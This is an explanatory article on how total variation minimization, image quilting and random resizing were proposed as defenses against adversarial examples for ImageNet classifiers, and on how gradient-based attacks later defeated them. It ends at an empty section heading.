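# Total variation minimization, image quilting and random resizing as defenses against adversarial images

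## What problem were these defenses meant to solve?

Total variation minimization, image quilting and random resizing alter an image just before a neural network classifies it. Researchers proposed all three in late 2017 as defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier get them wrong. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, rebuilt each image either from a random subset of its own pixels (total variation minimization) or from small patches of clean images (image quilting). Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger black frame. Both groups reported strong results against existing attacks, but by February 2018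 other researchers had reduced both kinds of defended classifier to 0% accuracy.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as its input. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of several standard networks, consists of 268,203 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The network predicts the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection both groups used for testing, has 1,000 labels.

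Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same algorithm with the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This gives a slope for each of the 268,203 pixel values, and the attacker changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

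*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single linear unit to explain why a change too faint to notice can fool a classifier. The unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Because this growth is proportional to $n$, a larger image allows a larger change in the sum with the same shift per input. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little, because its contributions cancel on average.

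The argument is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues took a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits. They also argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. In their best-known example, the network GoogLeNet changes its label for a photograph from panda to gibbon after a change of 0.007 per value, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image in that network's scaling.

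### How small is small?

Any claim about an attack or a defense needs a limit on how far the attacker may go. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual distances between an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, of which two matter here:

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i-x'_i|, \qquad \|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

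The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than the limit. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, so an attacker under an L2 limit can make a few large changes or many tiny ones. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and authors often write L-infinity limits as fractions of that range. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to 8. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who broke both defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write this limit as 8/256, which also rounds to 0.031. For one of their attacks, Xie and colleagues give limits of 2, 5 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or roughly 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039.

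The raw L2 distance grows with the size of the image, so researchers rescale it. Root-mean-square (RMS) distortion, $\|x-x'\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, is roughly the typical change per value. It equals the L-infinity distance when every value changes by the same amount, such as 0.031, and is smaller otherwise. Guo and colleagues instead use the normalized L2 dissimilarity, $\|x-x'\|_2/\|x\|_2$, which is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. Multiplying this by the RMS of the image's pixel values, around 0.5 for an ordinary photograph, gives the RMS distortion. The normalized dissimilarity of 0.06 that Guo and colleagues used in several tests is therefore an RMS distortion of about 0.03.

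This conversion also settles a discrepancy in the attack paper. Athalye and colleagues give their perturbation budget against Guo's defenses as a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01, but list the equivalent RMS perturbation as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the results table. The correct figure must be 0.005, because an RMS perturbation of 0.05 would require an image whose pixel values had an RMS of 5, and pixel values here can't exceed 1.

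### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from the same paper as the panda, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every value by the full allowance:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct label. The method takes little computation and does not search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification.

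Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterated form, usually written I-FGSM. The attacker takes many shorter steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that the total change never exceeds $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps, and if a step goes outside the limit, it moves back to the nearest image within it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed DeepFool to measure how robust a network is. This attack also takes many steps, but it has no fixed perturbation budget. At each step, the attacker treats the classifier as linear around the current image, estimates where the nearest boundary with another label is, and moves the image there. The attack stops once the label changes, so the perturbation tends to be very small.

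The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the search into one optimization problem and solves it over many steps. In the form that Xie and colleagues used, the attacker minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2 + c \cdot \max\left(Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -k\right)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second falls as some wrong label overtakes the correct one, and it stops falling once the wrong label leads by a margin $k$; the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. To keep pixel values legal, the attacker writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(\omega)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $\omega$.

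Attacks that take many steps beat one-step attacks against an undefended network. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the many-step attack DeepFool left Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, with 0% accuracy, while the one-step attack FGSM, at its various strengths, left about a third of the images correctly classified. But Xie and colleagues also stress that a many-step perturbation, because it is fitted so closely to one network, may fail on another, whereas a cruder one-step perturbation often transfers, meaning that it fools networks it wasn't designed for. Much of the hope behind the 2017 defenses rested on this weakness of many-step attacks.

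### What the attacker knows and wants

Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers by their knowledge. Their gray-box attacker knows the network and its weights but not what the defender does to the image before classifying it. Their black-box attacker knows neither the network nor the defense. To test this case, they made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, and tried them on networks that were trained differently. A white-box attacker knows both the network and the defense. When the defense is random, Athalye and colleagues let a white-box attacker know the distribution the defender draws from but not the particular draw.

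Definitions of these terms vary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who can observe only a model's outputs. The gray-box case needs the most care here. A gray-box attacker computes gradients for the undefended classifier, and the test measures whether the resulting perturbation survives a defensive step that the attacker did not account for. Guo and colleagues' abstract reports that 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks were eliminated, and both figures are for attackers who ignore the defense.

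An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must output a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its labels are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed just by getting one breed of terrier classified as another. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, with target labels picked at random.

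### A step in front of the classifier

All three defenses keep the classifier $f$ and put a preprocessor $g$ in front of it, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor should return an image that looks much like the original, $g(x) \approx x$, while disturbing the attacker's perturbation enough to make it harmless.

The other defenses available in 2017 did not work well. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Adversarial training, which trains a network on both adversarial and clean images, took a lot of computation at the scale of ImageNet, and its effectiveness could depend heavily on the attack used in training. Guo and colleagues tested one such network, trained on FGSM examples, and found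 that it classified 69% of FGSM images correctly but fewer than 2% of DeepFool images.

Preprocessing the image was meant to avoid both problems. Xie and colleagues said that random resizing needed no retraining and very little computation, and that it could be used with different networks and other defenses. Guo and colleagues argued that altering the image requires no assumptions about which attack produced it, so protection should carry over from one attack to the next. The claim of easy installation fits random resizing better than it fits the other two defenses. Total variation minimization and quilting worked best when Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier on images processed the same way, which is much more work than adding a step to an existing network.

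### Obfuscated gradients

A preprocessor can stop a gradient attack in two ways. It might remove the adversarial examples, so that no small change to $x$ makes $f(g(x))$ wrong, or it might leave them in place but deprive the attacker of the gradients needed to find them. Athalye and colleagues call the second effect obfuscated gradients when the defense's design causes it by making the gradients missing, wrong or random. They describe several types, two of which apply to the defenses of Guo and Xie.

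Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, typically because some step has no usable derivative. For example, suppose a preprocessor rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. A value of 0.49 rounds to 3/7, or 0.43, and so does every value close to it, so the derivative at 0.49 is zero and backpropagation returns nothing useful. But if the attacker raises the value by 0.02, well within the 0.031 limit, it rounds to 4/7, or 0.57. The classifier then receives a change about seven times larger than the one the attacker made, so rounding may give the attacker more room to do damage even though the derivative is zero.

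A defense that makes random choices each time it runs has stochastic gradients. The attacker can compute a gradient, but that gradient applies to one set of choices, and the defense will make new ones when it processes the attacker's image. A change that raises the loss at one image size and position may do little at another.

Random resizing and padding produces stochastic gradients, while total variation minimization and quilting combine randomness with steps that are hard or impossible to differentiate. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues attribute the strength of their defenses to this "non-differentiable nature" and "inherent randomness". Gray-box and black-box tests could not show whether those properties protected the classifier or only defeated the attacks then in use.

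### From posting to defeat

Guo and colleagues submitted their paper on October 31, 2017, and it appeared online in November. Xie and colleagues followed with theirs on November 6. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted both as posters for its 2018 meeting, held in Vancouver from April 30 to May 3.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted their attacks in February 2018, before ICLR opened and, according to Wiyatno and colleagues, "shortly after the acceptance decision". They substituted an approximate derivative for steps that had none, and averaged gradients over many draws to handle randomness. In their slides, they counted 13 defense papers at ICLR that year, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The attacks reduced six of those nine, including the defenses of Guo and Xie, to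 roughly 0% accuracy.

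## How do total variation minimization and image quilting rebuild an image?

Guo and colleagues looked for image transformations that would disturb the structure of adversarial perturbations while leaving enough of the picture for a network to recognize. Three of the five they tried, random cropping, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (rounding colors to fewer levels), modify the input image. The other two, total variation minimization and image quilting, construct a new image that resembles it.

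### Total variation minimization

Rudin, Osher and Fatemi published total variation minimization in 1992 as a way to remove noise from images. Guo and colleagues, who call it "total variance minimization", combined it with random deletion of pixels. For every pixel location and color channel, the preprocessor decides at random whether to keep the value or drop it. The chance of dropping is 0.5, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, loses about half of them. The preprocessor then computes the simplest image that agrees with the remaining values, by solving

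$$\min_{z}\; \|X \odot (z-x)\|_2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \mathrm{TV}_p(z)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming image, which may be adversarial, and $z$ is the rebuilt one. The mask $X$ is 1 where the preprocessor kept a value and 0 where it dropped one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term measures the error on the kept values only. The paper's formula has $1-X$ in place of $X$, which conflicts with the text, where $X=1$ marks a kept value. The solver in Guo and colleagues' released code follows the text. At a dropout rate of 0.5 the slip would make no practical difference, because a mask and its opposite are equally likely.

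The second term is the total variation, which measures how much neighboring pixels differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}_p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{N} \|z(i,:,k)-z(i-1,:,k)\|_p + \sum_{j=2}^{N}\|z(:,j,k)-z(:,j-1,k)\|_p\right]$$

For each color channel $k$, the formula subtracts every row of pixels from the next row, takes the length of each difference, and adds up the lengths. It then does the same with the columns. Guo and colleagues set $p=2$, which makes each length Euclidean. A flat gray image has a total variation of zero, and noise raises it. A larger weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}$ gives a smoother image but allows more error on the kept values. Guo and colleagues fixed this weight at 0.03 in all their experiments.

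The objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. It is still awkward to minimize because the total variation has a kink wherever neighboring pixels are equal and ties every pixel to its neighbors. Guo and colleagues used the split Bregman method, which treats the differences between neighbors as separate unknowns and alternates between two easier problems. First, the solver holds the differences fixed and updates the pixels. Apart from some correction terms, the released code sets a dropped pixel to the average of its four neighbors and a kept pixel to a weighted average, with weight 1/9 on its original value and 2/9 on each neighbor. Then the solver holds the pixels fixed and shrinks the differences toward zero. The correction terms carry any mismatch between the pixels and the differences into the next round. The code sweeps over the pixels ten times per round and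 stops after 100 rounds, or sooner if the image has nearly stopped changing.

In Guo and colleagues' example, an I-FGSM perturbation with a normalized dissimilarity of 0.075 almost disappears from the photograph's smooth background. The method also alters textured areas, but they expected this to do limited harm because nobody had designed those changes to mislead the network.

### Four gray pixels

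Suppose four pixels in a row all have a gray value of 0.50, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.03 changes them to 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47. Their total variation rises from 0 to 0.18, because each of the three neighboring pairs now differs by 0.06.

If the preprocessor randomly keeps pixels 1 and 3, both kept values are 0.53. A flat strip of 0.53 fits them perfectly and has no variation, so it is the solution. If the preprocessor keeps pixels 2 and 4, the solution is a flat strip of 0.47. The alternation disappears in both cases, and the gray level that replaces it depends on which pixels were kept.

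When the draw includes neighboring pixels with different values, the result depends on the weight. Suppose the preprocessor keeps pixels 1 and 2, whose values are 0.53 and 0.47. The released code penalizes the squared error, whereas the printed formula penalizes the plain length. With the squared error, a weight of 0.03 is just enough to bring both pixels to 0.50, so the rebuilt strip matches the original exactly. If the gap were larger, part of it would remain, which is how real edges in a photograph are preserved.

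Now suppose the attacker instead uses the same allowance to raise all four pixels to 0.53. Every kept pixel is 0.53, so the solution is a flat 0.53 as long as the preprocessor keeps at least one. The whole perturbation gets through on every such draw, because total variation minimization treats a slightly brightened gray the same as a gray that was always that bright.

Guo and colleagues reasoned that the rebuilt image would be free of the perturbation because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". But FGSM perturbations aren't localized, since FGSM changes every value by the full allowance. After half the values are dropped, the rest still contain the perturbation, and any part of it that varies slowly across the image can be recovered from them. The method works against perturbations that change abruptly from pixel to pixel, and an attacker who doesn't know about the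 method has no reason to avoid them.

### Image quilting

Efros and Freeman developed image quilting in 2001 to synthesize textures by stitching together small pieces of existing pictures. For Guo and colleagues, its attraction was that the pieces could come entirely from clean images. They took 1,000,000 patches of 5 by 5 pixels from ImageNet's training photographs. The preprocessor rebuilds an incoming image as follows:

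1. It divides the image into overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels. In the code that Guo and colleagues released, neighboring patches overlap by two pixels, so a 224 by 224 image needs a grid of 73 by 73 patches, or 5,329 in total.
2. For each patch, it searches the database for the $K$ nearest neighbors in pixel space. A color patch is a list of 75 numbers, and the nearest neighbors are the clean patches whose lists have the smallest Euclidean distance from it. The code compresses the lists and searches only part of the database each time, so the matches are approximate.
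3. It picks one of the $K$ neighbors at random, each with the same probability, and puts it where the original patch was.
4. Where the new patch overlaps patches already in place, it chooses a seam. A graph-cut algorithm finds the dividing line along which the pixels on either side differ least, and each side of the line keeps its own patch. Without this step the rebuilt image would show a grid of visible edges.

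$K$ was 10 in most of the experiments. In the first two it was 1, so quilting always used the nearest patch and involved no random choice.

A quilted image contains no pixels from the attacker. Guo and colleagues gave this as the motivation for the defense, and added that a database of real patches is unlikely to contain the structures found in adversarial images. For instance, if a faint checkerboard covers a plain gray patch, the closest match is probably a clean patch of plain gray. But the attacker's pixels still determine which patches the search returns. A gray patch the attacker has brightened from 0.50 to 0.53 will match clean patches of about 0.53, so an even shift can remain after quilting, as it does after total variation minimization.

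Like rounding, the search can also enlarge a change. If the only gray patches in a small database had values of 0.48 and 0.54, raising a patch from 0.50 to 0.53 would switch its match from 0.48 to 0.54, turning a change of 0.03 into one of 0.06. A database of a million patches would have much smaller gaps between plain grays, but probably not between textured patches, which can differ in 75 values.

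With $K=1$, a small change to the input usually leaves every nearest neighbor the same, so the rebuilt image is identical. Because the output changes only in such jumps, quilting is a clear case of shattered gradients.

### Adding the preprocessor to an ordinary network

Guo and colleagues ran five experiments on ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-50 with untargeted versions of FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and plotted accuracy against normalized dissimilarity. To reach larger dissimilarities with Carlini-Wagner, they found a small perturbation and multiplied it by a constant, which is a weaker attack than searching for the most damaging perturbation of the larger size.

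The first experiment was a gray-box test on an ordinary ResNet-50, with the preprocessor running only at test time. The network classified about 76% of clean images correctly. Without a defense, FGSM succeeded on 80% to 90% of images, and the other attacks succeeded on nearly all of them.

Total variation minimization and quilting each restored accuracy to between 30% and 40%. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, but it was well below 76% even on clean images. Much of the shortfall therefore came from quilting itself, which produced images unlike those the network was trained on.

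Cropping did better than either total variation minimization or quilting. The defense took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each image, enlarged them to full size, and averaged the network's predictions, which were correct for 40% to 60% of the images. Guo and colleagues pointed out that the comparison favored cropping, since the ResNet-50 had been trained on randomly cropped images but not on quilted ones.

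### Retraining on rebuilt images

In the second experiment, Guo and colleagues removed that disadvantage by training new ResNet-50 networks on images transformed in the same way as the test images. They then tested these networks on the adversarial images from the first experiment. Accuracy rose sharply for every transformation used in retraining. Quilting now defended against 80% to 90% of all four attacks, even as the dissimilarity approached 0.08.

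Retraining adapted the network to rebuilt images, but it also produced a different network from the one the attacker had used to compute gradients, so Guo and colleagues classed this as a black-box test. Part of the improvement could have come from perturbations that failed to transfer from the old network to the new one, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of quilting.

The third experiment, also black-box, combined transformations and added other network architectures. The combination of quilting and total variation minimization gave the prediction from the quilted image a weight of 0.5 and each of ten predictions from separately drawn total variation reconstructions a weight of 0.05. The fullest version also averaged predictions over ten random crops of the rebuilt images. All the adversarial images came from the ordinary ResNet-50 and had an average dissimilarity of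 0.06.

The best result came from Inception-v4, a larger network, with all three transformations. It correctly classified between 70.4% and 71.5% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack, compared with 75.1% of clean images. The paper estimates that combining transformations added one or two percentage points of accuracy, and changing the architecture added two or three. Inception-v4 was also more accurate to begin with.

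### Attacking the retrained networks

In the fourth experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of the retrained networks and generated new adversarial images against those networks. This was another gray-box test, although the paper calls it white-box in one sentence. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction offered little protection. Networks that used cropping, total variation minimization or quilting classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly.

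The fifth experiment compared those three with ensemble adversarial training, for which Tramèr and colleagues had trained a network on FGSM images made against several other networks. The table gives percentage accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.06. Its first column comes from the third experiment and shows the retrained quilting network's accuracy when the attacker used the ordinary ResNet-50 instead.

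| Attack | Quilting, black-box | Quilting, gray-box | TVM, gray-box | Cropping, gray-box | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07 | 69.66 | 66.29 | 65.41 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 65.45 | 39.55 | 31.37 | 49.52 | 69.15 |
| I-FGSM | 65.59 | 33.22 | 40.99 | 43.89 | 5.07 |
| DeepFool | 65.20 | 34.54 | 44.69 | 44.92 | 1.84 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.11 | 30.51 | 48.41 | 41.06 | 22.23 |

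The two quilting columns are the most informative. Both describe a ResNet-50 trained and tested on quilted images, with almost the same accuracy when there is no attack. When the attacker computed gradients on the right network, still without accounting for the quilting, accuracy under I-FGSM fell from 65.59% to 33.22%, and the drop was about as large for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Roughly half of quilting's apparent strength in the black-box tests therefore depended on the attacker having the wrong weights.

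Against DeepFool, the adversarially trained network was 1.84% accurate. Each of the three transformations was 18 to 24 times as accurate, and combining them raised accuracy to 51.51%. Adversarial training was more accurate only against FGSM, the attack used in that training.

But the attackers in this comparison could compute gradients through the entire adversarially trained system, which had no preprocessor, and through only part of the others. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favored their defenses, but they point out that adversarial training had seen FGSM in advance, whereas their defenses assumed nothing about the attack. These differences don't offset each other, because the 1.84% figure measures adversarial training against an attacker who knew the whole defense, and the paper has no such figure for total variation minimization or quilting.

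The ranking of attacks is also hard to explain. Total variation minimization did worst against FGSM, the crudest attack, and best against Carlini-Wagner, while quilting did the reverse. The first result would make sense if many-step perturbations are easier to disrupt because they are fitted closely to one network's response to one image, but that would not explain the result for quilting. Guo and colleagues had suspected from the rebuilt images that the two defenses work in different ways, and the results are consistent with that.

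### What the defenses cost

Even after retraining, rebuilding an image loses information that the network could have used. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly. The network retrained for total variation minimization got 66.29% right and the one for quilting 69.66%, so the defenses lower accuracy by roughly ten and six percentage points, respectively, even when no one is attacking. Averaging over both transformations brought a ResNet-50 to 72.38%.

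Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, regarded lost accuracy on clean images as the biggest obstacle for most defenses that transform the input. They proposed a method that swaps a few pixels with near neighbors and then smooths the result, without any retraining. They also wrote that quilting alone does not give satisfactory results and needs total variation minimization to support it. The black-box figures from Guo and colleagues mostly don't support this. For a ResNet-50 under attack, adding total variation minimization to quilting raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, and it slightly lowered accuracy against Carlini-Wagner. On clean images, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

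Both transformations also take a lot of computation. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that total variation minimization slows every prediction because the solver has to run again for each input. Quilting needs thousands of database searches per image. According to the instructions included with Guo and colleagues' code, it is too computationally intensive to run during training, so anyone retraining a network has to quilt the training photographs beforehand and store the results. The full combination is slower still, because each classification runs the network 110 times, on ten crops from each of ten total variation reconstructions and one quilted image.

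### Why the defenses combined two obstacles

Guo and colleagues accepted Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They criticized earlier defenses for violating it and sought a defense that would still work against an attacker who knew something about it. They thought that how well a transformation works in practice depends on whether an attacker can build it into the attack. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of those around it, is probably a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through the filter and use all the usual attacks.

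Guo and colleagues argued that total variation minimization and quilting are difficult to differentiate through. The output of total variation minimization is the solution to an optimization problem that changes with each random mask. Quilting selects a patch from a list, which is a discrete choice with no gradient. Researchers had already found smooth approximations for some discrete choices, and Guo and colleagues considered using them, but thought that quilting's graph cuts would make this hard.

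The second obstacle for an attacker is randomness. With a fixed preprocessor, the attacker has to fool the network on only one rebuilt image. With a random one, the same perturbation has to work across the whole distribution of possible rebuilt images, which is harder. Total variation minimization has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible masks for a 224 by 224 image, and quilting with $K=10$ has $10^{5{,}329}$ ways to choose its patches.

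The two obstacles could also reinforce each other. An attacker who found an approximate derivative for one mask would have a direction suited to that mask, but the defense would draw a different mask next time. To handle the randomness by averaging gradients over many draws, the attacker would first need a usable gradient for each draw. Guo and colleagues did not spell out this interaction, but it is the strongest reason to combine both properties in one defense, and it explains why they expected an attack to be difficult even for someone who knew both the network and the transformation. They considered adversarial training weaker in this respect because an adversarially trained network is differentiable, so the standard attacks apply to it directly.

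The randomness makes the attacker's task harder when the rebuilt images differ more from mask to mask, which the number of possible masks doesn't measure. The four-pixel strip has 16 possible masks, and the uniform shift comes through unchanged under all but the one that keeps no pixels. If a perturbation has the same effect under nearly every mask, the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defense will draw.

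Their experiments give limited support to the argument. Guo and colleagues concluded from the gray-box results that randomness is particularly crucial, because the random transformations (cropping, total variation minimization and quilting) beat the deterministic ones (JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction). But the two groups differ in other ways too. For example, JPEG compression at the quality they used alters an image far less than deleting half of its values does. A direct test would have compared total variation minimization using one fixed mask with the same method using a new mask each time, but they reported no such test. Quilting also achieved its 80% to 90% in the second experiment without randomness, since it used $K=1$.

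The experiments provide even less evidence about non-differentiability. Cropping is easy to differentiate, yet it beat quilting against every attack in the gray-box table. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction were the weakest defenses, although both involve rounding, which has no useful derivative. None of the attackers tried to take a gradient through any of the transformations, so these results aren't evidence against the argument.

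The code from Guo and colleagues includes part of a better test, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with optional settings for total variation, random cropping and random pixel dropping. These settings are off by default, and the paper reports no results for an attack that uses them. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed to get around their transformations to future work, and Athalye and colleagues soon developed such attacks.

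## How does random resizing and padding work, and what did its first tests show?

Random resizing and padding relies on random choices alone, unlike total variation minimization and quilting. Since many-step perturbations transfer poorly between networks, Xie and colleagues reasoned that they might also fail on the network they were made for if the image were slightly enlarged or shifted a few pixels sideways.

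### Two random layers

The defense picks a whole number $r$ at random from 299 to 330. Its first layer resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, which makes it at most about 10% wider and taller. The second layer places the resized image at a random position in a 331 by 331 pixel frame and fills the rest with black pixels (zeros). If $r$ is 320, for example, 11 columns and 11 rows are left over. The layer might put four of the columns to the left of the image and seven to the right, with nine of the rows above it and two below.

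The padded image then goes to an ordinary network. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so the networks in these tests could process 331 by 331 pixels without retraining. Larger changes in size would noticeably lower accuracy on clean images, so the range of sizes has to stay narrow. This limits how much randomness the defender can add.

An image of side $r$ leaves $331-r$ spare columns, and the layer can put any number of them on the left, from none to all. That gives $332-r$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones, or $(332-r)^2$ in total. Adding up all the sizes gives

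$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 33^2+32^2+\cdots+2^2 = \frac{33\cdot 34\cdot 67}{6}-1 = 12{,}528$$

These 12,528 patterns are not equally likely. If the defense picks each of the 32 sizes with the same probability, each of the four patterns at size 330 has a 1 in 128 chance of being chosen, while each of the 1,089 patterns at size 299 has a 1 in 34,848 chance. Many patterns are also nearly the same, since moving the picture by one pixel counts as a new pattern.

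### Every pattern has a gradient

Suppose the attacker has settled on one size and one position. Every value in the framed image is then either zero or a weighted sum of values in the original image, and the weights depend only on the pattern. If $t$ stands for the pattern, the preprocessor is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, $g_t(x)=A_t x$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(A_t x, y) = A_t^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=A_t x}$$

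The attacker backpropagates through the network to get a slope for each value in the padded image, discards the slopes for the black border, and maps the rest back onto the original 299 by 299 grid. This gives the exact gradient for that pattern of resizing and padding, and standard machine learning software computes it automatically. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reused resizing and padding to strengthen attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, which calls them "random and differentiable transformations".

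So the only thing the attacker doesn't know is the value of $t$ that the defense will draw. Any protection against an attacker who knows how the defense works would have to come from this randomness.

### The cost on clean images

Xie and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-101, Inception-ResNet-v2, and a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 to which Tramèr and colleagues had applied ensemble adversarial training. They used 5,000 validation images that all four networks classified correctly. Because the random resizing and padding made results vary slightly, they ran each defended network three times and averaged the results.

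Adding the two layers lowered accuracy on these clean images by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, to 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for ResNet-v2-101, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 99.2% for its adversarially trained version. In their slides, Xie and colleagues explain that a network trained on a dataset as large as ImageNet already tolerates some change in scale and padding.

The test used only images that all four networks had originally classified correctly, so the change in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs could be smaller or larger than these figures. Every network started at 100%, so the test could show losses but no gains, although resizing might correct some images that a network had originally got wrong. But images that all four networks classify correctly are probably easier than average, and resizing might cause more errors on harder ones. The figures also aren't directly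 comparable with the drops of six to ten points that Guo and colleagues measured for quilting and total variation minimization on images of all kinds.

### Three attackers

In their main tests, Xie and colleagues gave every attacker the network's weights but varied what each knew about the resizing and padding layers. One attacker did not know about the layers and attacked the original network. Another knew about them and computed gradients through one fixed pattern, which kept the image at its original size and added 16 black pixels on each side.

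The best-informed attacker looked for a single perturbation that would make the network fail on 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding. Twenty of these came from resizing the image to 299, 307, 315 and 323 pixels and placing each version in the four corners and the center. The last used an image of 331 pixels, which fills the frame and has only one position. The defense never resizes to 331 pixels, so it cannot produce that last pattern. The other 20 are about 0.16% of the 12,528 patterns it can produce. Because this attack took much more computation, Xie and colleagues ran it on only 500 of the images.

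This evaluation was more demanding than Guo and colleagues', because none of Guo's attackers took a gradient through the preprocessor. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the number after FGSM is the L-infinity limit on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Inception-v3 without the layers | With layers, attacker unaware | With layers, one fixed pattern | With layers, 21 fixed patterns | Adversarially trained network with layers, 21 fixed patterns |
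|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 | 88.9 |
| FGSM, 5 | 31.1 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 34.0 | 87.5 |
| FGSM, 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 | 86.1 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the undefended Inception-v3 on every image. The resizing and padding layers raised accuracy to 96.9% against an attacker unaware of them. An attacker who computed gradients through one fixed pattern did no better, leaving accuracy at 97.4%. Using 21 patterns lowered accuracy to 62.9%, which undid about a third of the protection with a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

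Inception-v3's lowest accuracy with the defense was 32.8%, under FGSM at a limit of 10/255. Without any defense, it was 33.0% accurate against FGSM at this limit, so the layers gave it essentially no protection once the attacker used 21 patterns. The two figures come from different numbers of images, but ResNet-v2-101 had a similar result, with 20.4% accuracy undefended and 21.7% defended.

Oddly, FGSM, which takes a single step, did more damage here than Carlini-Wagner, which takes many. Athalye and colleagues list this among the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. A many-step attack with the same knowledge should do at least as well, so if it does worse, its search has probably failed. The comparison isn't quite even, because FGSM used the largest perturbation allowed while Carlini-Wagner kept the perturbation as small as possible. The Carlini-Wagner search did succeed on the attacker's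 own 21 patterns, where it left Inception-v3 with 0.6% accuracy, but many of the perturbations fitted to those patterns failed on the others.

Adversarial training helped against FGSM, the kind of attack the layers handled worst. On its own, the adversarially trained network had little resistance to many-step attacks, with 0.9% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner. With the layers added, its accuracy stayed above 86% in every test. Xie and colleagues had combined the two defenses to cover both kinds of attack, and they recommended this version.

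### What a single pixel can do

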